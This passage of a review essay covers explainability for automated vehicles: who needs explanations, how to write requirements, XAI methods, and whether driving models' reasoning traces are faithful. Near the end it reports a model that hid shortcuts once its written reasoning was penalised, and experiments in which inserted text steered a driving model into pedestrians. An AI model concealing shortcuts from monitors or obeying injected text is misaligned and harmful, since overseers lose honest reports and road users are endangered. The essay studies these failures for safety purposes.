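Resembling human drivers is therefore weak evidence of tracking. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues tested how well models predicted a human driver's path from recorded data. The best model received the centre line of the route and no information about other road users. It matched human driving well on average but could not have responded to a cyclist. In simulations where the planner controlled the car, simple rules did better than the learned planners they compared.

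Designers can add reasons during training through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises in simulation and receives rewards for progress and penalties for collisions or leaving the road. Lu, Fu and colleagues, in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), trained a planner on more than 100,000 miles of city driving, combining imitation with simple rewards of this kind. Failures in the most difficult scenarios fell by over 38 percent compared with imitation alone. But the rewards still act as weights that trade one reason against another, and if a designer sets the penalty for crowding a cyclist too low, the car will again pass too close. Hard constraints during training avoid some of these trade-offs, but only in situations the training covers.

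A rule checker works after training. The network proposes paths, and separate software rejects any that leave less than a safe distance or break a ranked rule. Suryana's scoring layer could also do this job, since it needs only the candidate paths and not the network's inner workings. The checker can catch only breaches of rules that somebody has written down, and it needs a safe fallback for when it rejects every path. If it relies on the same perception as the network, it will also miss any cyclist the network misses.

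Suryana also suggests running the method in reverse, to infer from a car's choices which weights could have produced them. In the example above, if the car crosses the line, its weight for delay must be greater than its weight for legality plus a tenth of its weight for safety. Many sets of weights satisfy that condition, and a learned planner may have no stable weights to find. An assessor therefore also needs to vary the situation, as *CARE Drive* does.

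### Who may set the weights

Suryana accepts that deciding whose reasons count, how much they count, and what score is acceptable takes normative judgement. Suryana also accepts that regulators could not use the method without large-scale validation and agreement between institutions. The interviews are not an adequate basis for those decisions, because they covered specialists, mainly from the Netherlands, the United States and Britain, and not the wider public.

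Passengers are poorly placed to set the weights when other people bear the risk. A passenger who could increase the weight on delay might save time by endangering the cyclist. She can reasonably choose gentler braking or a slower route, though. Manufacturers know the software best, but they have a commercial incentive to favour shorter journeys. Public authorities should therefore set the safety minimum and decide when a car may break a traffic rule. Manufacturers should tune the rest and disclose how they did it. Suryana points out that an authority could examine the scores without seeing a company's source code. It would still need to check that the scores measure the right things, as the closest pass shows.

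Treating the law as the preference of one "policymaker" among three is also somewhat odd. Legislators don't usually mean a solid line to be weighed against somebody's meeting, and the specialist who refused to rank the three parties had a point. If a rule regularly produces bad results, the authorities can change it for everyone. One of Suryana's interviewees noted that British drivers may already overtake a cyclist in this situation if she is travelling below 10 mph. The simulated cyclist was doing about 3 mph, so under that rule the car could legally have passed her with a wide gap.

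## Deciding who needs an explanation, of what, and when

A planner can weigh everyone's reasons sensibly even when nobody in or near the car knows what the car is about to do. A passenger stuck behind a cyclist may mistake the wait for a breakdown, and needs to be told why the car is waiting. The engineer who set the planner's weights may not know which of them caused the wait, and needs a different explanation that identifies them.

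*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as information that helps a representative of a target group understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. The definition is useful because it requires designers to name the group and the goal before choosing any wording. For example, "let a passenger tell a normal stop from a breakdown, so that she knows whether to call for help" includes a testable goal, unlike "help passengers understand the car".

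### Eight recipients

Omeiza and Kunze, in *Explainability*, divide recipients of explanations into three classes: end users; developers and technicians; and regulators, auditors, investigators and insurers. Their list omits remote assistants and courts, which the table below includes. The table's entries are starting points that a designer would have to adapt to a particular system.

| Recipient | Question | Decision the answer serves | Time available | Detail | Test of success |
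|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | What can't the car handle? | Whether and how to take over | Seconds | One hazard, one action | Drivers respond safely and in time |
| Passenger | Why did it do that? | Stay aboard, call for help or get out | Seconds to minutes | One sentence, more on request | Passengers can tell a normal stop from a fault |
| Pedestrian | Will it stop for me? | Whether to step out | A second or two | One signal | Pedestrians stay back when the car will not yield |
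| Remote assistant | What does the car need to know, and what will it do with my answer? | Answer, or keep the car where it is | Seconds | Live view and intended action | Few errors on scenes with known answers |
| Engineer | What changed the car's choice? | What to fix | Hours to weeks | Internal data and training history | Changing the stated cause changes the choice |
| Investigator | What did the software detect, predict and choose? | Finding the cause, recommending changes | Weeks to months | Timed sequence with the data behind it | A second team reaches the same account |
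| Regulator | Will this happen again elsewhere? | Approve, restrict or recall | Days to months | Patterns across the fleet | The account holds in cases the company did not pick |
| Court | Who could have foreseen and prevented this? | Liability | Months to years | Plain account, open to challenge | Opposing experts can check it against the same data |

Even people with similar jobs may need different information. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), experts rated maps, routes and trip details as more important for remote assistance, and highlighted signs, lights and road users as more important for remote driving. However, their overall ratings for the two jobs did not differ significantly. The school bus on East Oltorf Street is another reason not to apply the distinction too strictly, because the remote assistant there needed a clear view of the bus's signals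 far more than a map.

A designer can simplify the cause of a car's behaviour for a passenger but shouldn't replace it with a different one. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, suggest that ordinary users may be better served by a plausible explanation they can understand than by the true one, but argue that investigators need the true reason, including how training produced it. The standard for ordinary users is too permissive for passengers. If a car has stopped because it can't determine its location, a passenger who is told it is waiting for traffic may stay aboard when she should get out. Sheh and Monteath also warn that users may be unable to tell the two kinds of explanation apart.

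Asking people whether they want explanations is a poor way to find out what they need. In a survey reported in *What's Happening* (2025), 27 of 30 people thought their trust would improve significantly if the car could explain itself. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes a "why-not mentality", in which people agree to an explanation because they don't think of its drawbacks.

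Letting people ask their own questions is more informative. Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, showed 17 people six half-minute driving videos each, including crashes and near-crashes, and collected over 300 questions. The participants tried to work out what the car was doing, disputed its decisions, and asked what such cars can do in general. A researcher posing as the car typed the replies, and had to say they didn't know whenever the answer wasn't in the notes on the video.

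### Writing the requirement

According to Obaidi and colleagues, an explainability requirement has to cover who needs the explanation, in what context, in what form and detail, and how someone will verify it. The requirement must be specific enough to test, but making it too strict may make it impossible to meet. The following requirement, for a takeover request in a level 3 car, uses example figures that a manufacturer would have to justify.

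When the car asks the driver to take over on a motorway, it must give the reason and the action required in at most ten spoken words and one symbol in the driver's line of sight, for example "Lane closed ahead. Take the wheel." The message must start at the same time as the request, at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself. It may name only the condition that triggered the request. If the software cannot identify that condition, the message must be "Fault. Take the wheel." In a simulator test with at least 60 drivers who are reading or watching a film, 95 percent must look at the road and take the wheel within eight seconds, and 90 percent must then choose a safe manoeuvre. Neither result may be worse than with an alarm alone. If the driver does not respond, the car must stop safely.

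It is important to compare spoken explanations with an alarm because words take time to hear. An explanation that slows drivers' reactions would fail even if they liked it. An investigator has more time than a driver and needs more evidence.

If a collision injures anyone, the manufacturer must give the investigating authority, within 14 days of a request, a written account of the 30 seconds before impact. For each change of plan, the account must state what the software detected, what it predicted each road user would do, which manoeuvres it compared and why it selected the one it did. The manufacturer must cite recorded data for each statement, mark anything it has inferred, and name whoever approved any design decision that contributed to the collision. An outside engineer must be able to reproduce the software's choices by running the recorded data through the same version, and to change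 each choice by removing its stated cause. If either test fails, the manufacturer must report the cause as unknown.

This requirement would have obliged Uber to name the person who approved the one-second suppression of emergency braking in the Tempe crash. The engineer's test is meant to catch unfaithful explanations. If removing the stated cause makes no difference to the outcome, it is probably not the cause. The exception is when two causes were each sufficient, in which case the engineer has to remove both.

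Sometimes it is better to change the system so that nobody needs the explanation, which Obaidi and colleagues call system adaptation. Tesla drivers who complained about braking for no reason would presumably rather have the braking fixed. Obaidi and colleagues also built a tool that uses a language model to help draft requirements and check them against ten quality properties. Six requirements engineers worked 23.5 percent faster with it, but 18 developers rated the resulting requirements about the same as those written by hand.

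Companies may find this harder than it looks. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) worked with eight practitioners at Daimler Truck to study requirements engineering (RE), the work of finding out, writing down and checking what a system must do. The practitioners thought aloud while working on Active Side Guard Assist, which watches for cyclists and pedestrians beside a turning lorry. They gathered requirements through interviews, brainstorming or task analysis. They wrote these up as structured text, use-case diagrams or graphs of competing goals, and checked them through user feedback, walkthroughs or a comparison with the law.

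The practitioners disagreed from the start about what an explanation was. While brainstorming, they drifted towards familiar properties such as safety and performance. Their written requirements overlapped with fairness and accountability, and they were unsure how to make the requirements measurable. When checking them, they often discussed whether the wording was clear instead of whether the explanation would help anyone. Those checking legal compliance struggled with abstract terms, had no lawyer to ask, and found that transparency conflicted with commercial confidentiality.

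These are preliminary results from one company, and no technique did well enough to recommend over the others. But the problems accumulated, and because the recipient's needs were unclear at the start, there was nothing to test at the end. It would make sense to agree first on who the recipient is and what she must decide, then write the test, and settle the wording last.

### Explanations and takeovers

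*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) distinguishes trusting a car from using it, understanding its limits, and being ready to resume control. An explanation can improve one of these without improving the others, so a designer should check which of them an experiment measured before relying on its results.

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) measured takeovers directly. They put 48 drivers in a simulated level 2 car that failed to deal with six hazards, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked car, and gave no warning. One group saw boxes projected onto the road view around the objects the car had detected, a second saw the car's planned path, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. During a failure, the hazard had no box, or the planned path ran straight through it, so an alert driver could spot the car's mistake.

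Drivers who saw the boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.61 points higher, on a scale up to 7, than drivers with no display. Adding the planned path to the boxes lowered this rating by 0.45 points compared with the boxes alone. The path increased trust by 15.5 points on its own and 20.8 with the boxes, when the average trust score was about 46. This extra trust was undesirable because the car was repeatedly failing to deal with hazards.

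None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over successfully, which they did in 186 of 218 recorded events. Drivers who reported more awareness succeeded more often, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays can help indirectly, by raising awareness. However, drivers rated their awareness after each event, and someone who has just avoided a crash may feel more aware for that reason. The experiment also had only a 43 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display, so the lack of a significant direct effect does not show that such displays are useless.

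### Explanations, trust and comfort

Passengers don't have to take over, so experiments with them mostly measure how they feel. Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When2Talk*, gave 41 people virtual-reality rides in the passenger seat of a driverless car. In one condition, a voice commented immediately on all six events. In the other, it commented immediately only on an emergency vehicle. It waited 20 seconds before mentioning a blocked drop-off point or a later arrival time, and stayed silent about a slowdown, roadworks and a pedestrian who crossed while passengers were watching the road.

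| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Immediate comments | Selective comments |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Appropriateness | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or not | 4.95 | 4.96 |
| Usefulness | 4.51 | 3.71 |

Delaying a message did not make it significantly less useful, but omitting it did. For the pedestrian, the usefulness rating fell from 4.71 to 2.39. Some passengers saw no need for commentary on what they could see through the windscreen, while others missed the confirmation that the car had noticed it. Those who already trusted automated cars tended to prefer the selective voice. The participants were all between 19 and 30, and 33 of them had no experience of automated vehicles, so giving newcomers more messages by default, with an option to reduce them, seems reasonable. A brief symbol might confirm that the car has detected a pedestrian without interrupting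 anyone.

*Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) compared explanations given before and after the car acted, in a simulator study with 32 participants. Explanations given beforehand were associated with more trust in the car and a stronger preference for it, but made no difference to anxiety or mental workload. An emergency stop leaves no time for an announcement, but together with Hamid and colleagues' results, these findings suggest that the car should announce planned manoeuvres in advance and save news about the arrival time for a pause.

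Wrong explanations can reduce people's confidence in a car's driving. In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), participants watched driving videos with explanations of what the car was doing and why. Some explanations were accurate, some gave the right action with the wrong reason, and some got both wrong. Errors reduced people's willingness to rely on the car and their confidence in its driving, even though the driving was the same. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), which reports on the same experiment, adds that when only the reason was wrong, people's judgements depended more on how difficult and potentially harmful the situation was.

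The participants' reaction was sensible, because a car that announces braking while it accelerates may well have a fault. But this reaction protects only people who notice the error, and a false reason for an action is usually harder to notice than a false description of it.

Vague explanations make errors even harder to notice. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023) used vague explanations that could hide every mistake in the car's perception. For instance, "traffic sign" doesn't reveal whether the car has detected a red or a green light. *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024) compared vague explanations with specific ones that revealed either a few perception errors or many. Specific explanations that revealed many errors provoked anxiety, distrust and a wish to take over. When specific explanations revealed few errors, about as many participants reported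 feeling less anxious as with vague explanations.

A company that judged its explanations by passengers' comfort would therefore have a reason to keep them vague whenever its cars perceived their surroundings poorly, even though the anxious passengers had understood their situation best. Trust is a bad measure of an explanation unless the experiment includes some untrustworthy cars.

### Explanations and understanding

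Molaei and colleagues tested understanding in a second experiment, with 83 people. After each driving video, participants received no explanation, a written explanation, answers to their own questions, or a written explanation followed by answers. The combination improved their understanding of the car's decisions compared with no explanation and with answers alone. Molaei and colleagues do not claim that it improved understanding more than the written explanation alone, so the text may account for most of the improvement. People may also need to be told something about what happened before they can ask a good question.

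The videos showed people driving, but the participants believed they were watching an automated car. The experiment therefore tests how well people follow an explanation of driving, and it can't show whether a real system would produce an accurate one.

Research reviewed by Hamid and colleagues suggests that giving the reason for an action improves understanding and trust more than describing the action alone. Omeiza and Kunze report a comparison of four types of explanation. "What" explanations described only the action, and "why" explanations gave its cause. "Why not" explanations contrasted the action with an alternative, and "what if" explanations described how different circumstances would have changed it.

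People who received "why not" explanations did best on the tasks in every type of event except near misses. They were also the only group whose positive comments about trust increased after the ride. A passenger who wonders why her car is waiting behind a cyclist probably wants to know why it doesn't overtake, so "I can't overtake because of the solid line" is a better answer than "I am following a cyclist."

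### From understanding to control

Explanations help with tracking when they let people anticipate or correct what a car does. A driver who sees no box around a pedestrian on the car's display can foresee that the car may not brake, and can brake herself. When Waymo's engineers learned that their cars were pulling away to avoid blocking school buses, they could see which reason the software prioritized and correct it. Explanations help with tracing when the people who approve a system understand it well enough to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want those people to include public officials as well as private companies and their technical experts.

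Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary to close responsibility gaps. Many people contribute to what a system does, and explaining an algorithm does not establish what each of them had a duty to do. A complex system may also be understandable only after the event, and only to a few experts with plenty of time. An explanation at that point does not mean that anyone could have prevented the harm or knew that preventing it was their job.

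The NTSB's reconstruction of the Tempe crash is about as good an explanation as anyone could ask for, but it came too late to help anyone in the car or on the road. In Key Largo, McGee had an accurate warning that cruise control would not brake, as well as a brake pedal, but having both the information and the power to act was not enough to prevent the crash.

Explainability is sometimes unnecessary for assigning blame, but it matters for preventing further crashes. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can adequately predict or explain its behaviour. Others can blame her for that decision without knowing why the vehicle later crashed. But without an explanation, she doesn't know what to fix, so she may have no better option than to withdraw the vehicle.

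Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) give explanations a larger role in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that a person can be responsible for a decision based on a machine's recommendation only if she knows the machine's reasons. Their example is a hiring manager whose software ranks a Black woman last. If he disagrees, he needs the software's reasons to judge whether the ranking reflects something he missed or is biased. A remote assistant considering a path the car has proposed is in a similar position, as long as she has time to think. Nobody has that time in a two-second emergency. Baum and colleagues are also less optimistic than Santoni de Sio and his co-authors about securing responsibility for fully autonomous systems.

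Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, starts from the idea, which goes back to Aristotle, that responsibility requires control over an action and knowledge of what one is doing. An explanation can provide the knowledge but not the control. Coeckelbergh also bases the case for explainability on the relation between the people responsible and those who may demand reasons from them. By that standard, the table of recipients should include the injured and the bereaved, who are owed an explanation even if they have no decision to make.

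The designer should check that each of the other recipients can act on what they learn. If a remote assistant can see that a car is about to pass a school bus but can't stop the car, the designer should give her a stop button before improving the explanation.

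## Producing explanations and checking that they are true

A driverless car is approaching a crosswalk at 40 km/h when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. A van is parked across the road. The car brakes, and an engineer wants to know why. She can use several methods, which produce very different kinds of explanation.

### Six ways to explain one braking car

A saliency map shows which parts of the camera image mattered most. Grad-CAM, a common version, starts from one of the network's outputs, such as the one for braking. It weights each visual pattern the network has detected by how strongly that output depends on it, then overlays the weighted sum on the image as a heat map. The map might highlight the area around the pedestrian's legs. The engineer then knows which area the network responded to, but not whether it responded to the person or to the stripes under her feet.

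Feature attribution divides an output among the inputs. SHAP does this with a formula from game theory for sharing a payout among players. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference each one makes. Suppose the software plans no braking on an empty road, braking at 3 metres per second squared for a pedestrian with no crosswalk nearby, 0.5 for an empty crosswalk, and 4.5 for both together. The pedestrian adds 3 if added first and 4 if added second, so her share is 3.5. The crosswalk adds 0.5 or 1.5, so its share is 1. A van that makes no difference gets 0. SHAP returns these shares as a ranked list, and they add up to the planned 4.5.

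A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. To explain why a car braked for a pedestrian, a program generates altered versions of the scene, keeps those in which the car no longer brakes, and returns the one closest to the original. The explanation might be, "If the pedestrian had been standing 60 cm further back, the car would not have braked." Such explanations are easy to understand, but each describes only one of many alternatives, and a search that is not restricted to realistic scenes can return one that could never occur.

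A structural causal model is a diagram of arrows from causes to effects, with an equation for each effect. Engineers draw the arrows from their knowledge of the software or use an algorithm to infer them from data. Here, the arrows might run from the crosswalk to the prediction that the pedestrian will cross, and then to the braking. The engineer can set the crosswalk to "absent", recalculate everything downstream and find that the planned braking falls from 4.5 to 3. This result will be wrong if the arrows are wrong.

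Some planners are interpretable by design, such as those that compare paths using ranked rules. If the car brakes for a pedestrian, an engineer can see from the calculation that driving on would have broken the rule on safe distances, while braking broke only the lower-ranked rule on comfort. This explains the planner's choice faithfully, but it doesn't show whether the software perceived the scene correctly. If the software had mistaken a shadow for a person, the planner would have produced the same calculation.

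Finally, a vision-language-action model can produce a language trace, which is easier to read than the other five but harder to check. An example is "Slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk."

### Matching the method to the evidence

A method can be useful to an engineer and still provide the wrong kind of evidence for a safety case. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) sets out a rubric for judging this, with 19 criteria derived from four documents: the University of York's AMLAS guidance on machine learning and the standards ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262. It divides the criteria among seven stages of a system's life and scores six methods against each. The six methods leave out planners that are interpretable by construction and add causal tracing, which follows a disturbance through the system to its effect.

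A method gets 2 points if its type of output satisfies a criterion, 1 if it does so partly and 0 if it cannot. Hazard identification has four criteria. The method has to provide a directed chain of cause and effect, give the size of each effect, allow for confounders (outside factors that influence both the supposed cause and its effect), and list the conditions that trigger a hazard. The structural causal model satisfies all four and scores 8 out of 8. The best non-causal method, the counterfactual explanation, scores 3. The lead of the causal methods is therefore:

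(8 − 3) ÷ 8 = 62.5%

Priyadershi and colleagues treat causal methods as necessary wherever this lead is at least 30 percent.

| Stage | Criteria | Lead of the best causal method |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 4 | 62.5% |
| Safety requirements | 2 | 0 |
| Data management | 3 | 50% |
| Model development | 1 | None; language traces score higher |
| Verification | 2 | 0 |
| Runtime monitoring | 3 | 0 |
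| Incident investigation | 4 | 50% |

Data management requires evidence of which conditions the training data does not adequately cover. Incident investigation requires evidence to locate the fault, separate its root cause from its symptoms, establish whether the trigger was already known, and help update the safety case. Changing any one score by one step leaves all three leads above 30 percent. The methods performed as follows across all 19 criteria.

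| Method | Satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Language trace | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

### Why a ranked list is not a chain

SHAP was the most frequent method in a survey of 84 papers on explainable driving, but it fails the first criterion for hazard identification. In the braking example, it ranks the pedestrian first and the crosswalk second. It would give the same ranking whether the crosswalk made the software expect the pedestrian to cross or made the car brake harder for anyone nearby. An engineer would fix these two designs in different places, but the ranking doesn't show which one the car uses. SHAP also gives the crosswalk a share of 1, although removing it from this scene reduces the braking by 1.5. The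 figures differ because SHAP also averages in the case where no pedestrian is present.

Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy gives the general reason. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its three levels with a car driving through a green light. Association concerns what is usually present when the car proceeds. Intervention concerns what the car would do if the light turned red. Counterfactuals concern whether the car, having proceeded, would still have done so if the light had been red. Priyadershi and colleagues place SHAP, Grad-CAM and language traces on the first level and argue that no engineering can raise them to the second. This somewhat understates what SHAP does, because changing a model's direct inputs is a kind of experiment on the model. But the result still doesn't show how one input affects another.

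The rubric's results also depend on how one reads the standards. Priyadershi and colleagues take "causal" evidence to mean evidence about interventions in Pearl's sense, and they acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. For hazard identification, two of the four criteria, on effect sizes and confounders, are their own formalisation of what the documents imply. Without those two, the causal model would score 4 out of 4 and the counterfactual explanation could score up to 3, so the causal model's lead might shrink to 25 percent, below their threshold. They did the scoring themselves and plan to have outside raters repeat it. They all work for NVIDIA, which also made the model and dataset in their pilot, though the rubric gives low scores to the language traces this model produces.

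### What happened in the pilot

In the pilot, Priyadershi and colleagues disturbed images from 1,996 real driving clips in seven ways, including fog, darkness and motion blur, and applied SHAP, a structural causal model and language traces to the results. Each method returned the type of output the rubric predicted, but the content of those outputs was much less impressive. The researchers rightly call matching the predicted type a sanity check and not a validation.

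SHAP ranked the active disturbance among its top five features in 52.9 percent of matched silent failures, cases where the end of the path moved by more than a metre but the trace didn't change. The causal model recovered only three of the seven types of disturbance. A looser statistical threshold added fog, but motion blur, rain and blocked sensors never appeared in the model's diagram. A simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips found effects for all seven. The learned diagnosis, which inferred the disturbance from its downstream symptoms, was right 30.4 percent of the time, compared with 30.8 percent for always guessing the most common answer.

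In one silent failure, a change in brightness altered the path of a car approaching a stop signal at low speed. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, the causal model's learned anomaly pointed to a symptom rather than the cause, and the language trace stayed the same. An assessor can therefore use the rubric to reject evidence of the wrong type, but shouldn't accept a causal model's answer just because it is presented as a causal graph. Priyadershi and colleagues suggest using SHAP or simple comparisons to find candidate causes, as long as nobody presents the result as the causal chain.

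### How driving models learn to write traces

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a driving model to give reasons. NVIDIA first taught the model to produce a path of 64 points covering about six seconds. It then built a dataset called Chain of Causation, which contains 700,000 video segments with written reasons.

Each reason is tied to a moment about half a second before the recorded car changed its behaviour. Labellers first watch the two seconds before that moment and list what might matter, such as a pedestrian or a red light. They then watch the next six seconds and choose the driver's decision from a fixed list of seven speed decisions and eight steering decisions. Finally, they write a sentence linking the decision to its causes. This order stops them from citing something the driver could not yet have seen. GPT-5 does most of the labelling by a similar procedure, and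 human-verified examples make up roughly a tenth of the data.

The model first learns to imitate these sentences together with the recorded paths. Reinforcement learning then uses three rewards. For the first, a second model grades the trace from 0 to 5 against the reference reason. For the second, a set of rules converts the path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate", and awards 1 if the trace matches them in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. The third favours paths that are smooth, avoid collisions and resemble human driving. When NVIDIA used only the first reward, the traces improved but agreed less with the paths, and the paths became less accurate.

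This training gives the model no information about why it acts as it does. The reasons in the dataset are guesses, by people or by GPT-5, about why somebody else braked. NVIDIA had no better source, because nobody knows the model's own reasons. From these guesses, the model learns to write explanations that an observer would find plausible.

*An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that chooses among four actions and then passes its decision to a component that selects from 21 possible reasons. Passing on the decision makes the reason more likely to suit the action, but a reason selected afterwards can't have produced the action. It may still name the right cause if both components relied on the same part of the image. A result counts as correct when both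 the action and the reason match human labels, but this comparison can't establish that the reason names the right cause.

Training the text directly can also backfire. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts then fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

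### Measuring agreement between trace and path

The simplest check on a trace is whether the car does what the trace describes. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, labelled 150 pairs of traces and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, a later NVIDIA model. They first judged each trace without looking at its path. A third of the traces were unreliable, mostly because they described something that wasn't in the scene, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable traces, 26 did not match their paths.

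The mismatched paths were unsafe more often than the matched ones (seven of 26, compared with two of 74), so Yu and colleagues built monitors that compare the trace with the path while the car is driving. A monitor that has only the path's coordinates can mistake following a bend for changing lanes. Adding lane information raised the monitors' F1 scores from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82. The F1 score penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect monitor scores 1. False alarms were still common, and some unsafe paths matched their traces perfectly.

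Bends in the road may also affect a more alarming result. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, checked whether each path ended on the side named in the trace. Alpamayo 1.5's paths did so in only 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance, while those of another model, AutoVLA, did so in 187 of 202. But if a car nudges left within its lane on a road that bends right, its path will end on the right. Many of Alpamayo's sideways moves are small nudges, so the test may overstate how often its paths contradict its traces.

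A monitor can also check whether the trace changes. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) disturbed the camera images of the earlier Alpamayo R1 and found that the path deviated 5.3 times as much when the trace changed as when it stayed the same. A changed trace is therefore a useful warning, but in the rubric's pilot, the trace changed in only 48.4 percent of the disturbed cases with the largest path deviations. A monitor using this signal would have missed more than half of those cases.

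### Agreement without causation

The 5.3-fold difference is a correlation. A badly disturbed image can spoil the trace and the path separately, just as a clear image of a pedestrian can produce both braking and a sentence about braking. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some models generate the text and the path from the same visual features without making the path depend on the text. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, conclude that agreement is necessary but not sufficient. A path computed through the trace will agree with it, but the two can also agree when the computation bypasses the trace.

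In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a model that seems to work this way. In simulated tests, the text and path of the ORION model agreed 74 to 100 percent of the time. Agreement for another model, Alpamayo 1.5, fell as low as 13 percent as it approached a stopped car, partly because the model had already slowed to a crawl while its text still called for slowing down. Anyone judging the two models by agreement would have trusted ORION more.

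The researchers then changed only the text. One text shortened the distance ORION planned to travel, and the same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by almost exactly as much. Repeating the word "depicts" over and over nearly doubled the effect. ORION's path depended on the presence of certain words, not on their meaning. Meaning did affect Alpamayo 1.5. On an empty road, a text about an imaginary car left it 20 metres behind its normal position after six seconds.

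When the researchers kept inserting text saying that the road was clear, Alpamayo 1.5 hit a pedestrian standing near the kerb in four out of four trials, and one standing in the middle of the lane in three out of four. It still stopped for a car blocking the lane, and it stopped every time when it used its own text. If the text helps to steer the car, a mistake in the text can cause a crash, so the design needs a separate safety check that the text cannot override.

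Other tests found a weaker influence. Manalu and colleagues used recorded images of real roads and reversed the meaning of the traces. After subtracting the effect of merely rewording the text, they found that this moved Alpamayo 1.5's path 14 to 19 percent as much as blanking its cameras did. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler affected ORION and AutoVLA more than changing its meaning did. When Chembu and colleagues gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons in a single scene, its path did not change.

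The disagreement probably comes from the images. Nguyen and colleagues used a simulator that looks unlike the real roads Alpamayo was trained on, which may have made the model worse at interpreting the images and more reliant on the text. They describe their figures as upper bounds. Alpamayo 1.5's text most likely has some effect on its path, but much less than its cameras do, and sometimes none.

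Removing the text entirely tests whether writing it helps a model drive. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that removing the written reasoning barely affected planning, while removing information about the car's own motion and route affected it a great deal. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that Alpamayo R1's paths were 11.8 percent more accurate on average when it wrote a reasoning trace. But they suppressed the trace by limiting the model to a single token of text, which also reduced the computation it did before producing a path. Writing a trace may help a model drive even if the trace does not give the real reason for what the model does.

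### A test for faithfulness

A test should check separately whether the thing named in the trace caused the car's behaviour and whether the written sentence helped produce that behaviour. An investigator mostly needs to know the first, because a trace that correctly names the pedestrian as the cause is faithful even if the car's path never depended on the words. The second matters to anyone who hopes to correct the car by correcting its text, or who fears that a wrong sentence could misdirect it.

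For the car at the crosswalk, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Run the model with its random choices fixed, and save the trace and the path. Feed the model's own trace back in through the editing tool, and check that the path stays the same.
2. Remove the named cause. Erase the pedestrian and her shadow from every camera image, run the model again, and measure how far the path moves and whether the car now keeps going.
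3. Put her back and erase something unnamed that takes up a similar part of the image, such as the parked van.
4. Change other things that could have caused the braking but don't appear in the trace, such as a car slowing down ahead.
5. Restore the images and change only the text. Replace the reason for braking with a reason for driving on, and compare the result with a harmless paraphrase.
6. Repeat this in many scenes, with the pass mark fixed in advance.

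The comparison with the van is essential because a model may react to any edited image. Chembu and colleagues offer a useful way to choose what to erase. They divide objects into active ones, which affect the car now; dormant ones, which could affect it within half a second; and distractors, which are visible but irrelevant. The van in step 3 should be a distractor.

Some invented results show how to read the test.

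| Change | Average shift in the path |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian erased | 2.4 m |
| Van erased | 0.3 m |
| Text reversed | 0.5 m |
| Text paraphrased | 0.4 m |
| Cameras blanked | 6.0 m |

Erasing the pedestrian moved the path 2.1 metres more than erasing the van, a difference equal to 35 percent of the effect of blanking the cameras. Reversing the text moved the path only 0.1 metres more than paraphrasing it. The pedestrian named in the trace did affect the path, but the sentence itself had almost no effect. If erasing the van had also moved the path by 2.4 metres, the test would have been inconclusive. If erasing the pedestrian had made no difference but removing the slowing car had, the trace would probably have been false.

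Editing the images takes as much care as the arithmetic. Manalu and colleagues had people rate three tools for erasing objects, chose one that also removes shadows and reflections, and discarded scenes where evidence of the object remained, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. In the scenes they kept, the new traces never mentioned the erased object, but the new paths didn't always follow the new traces, so an assessor who checked only the text would have passed every scene.

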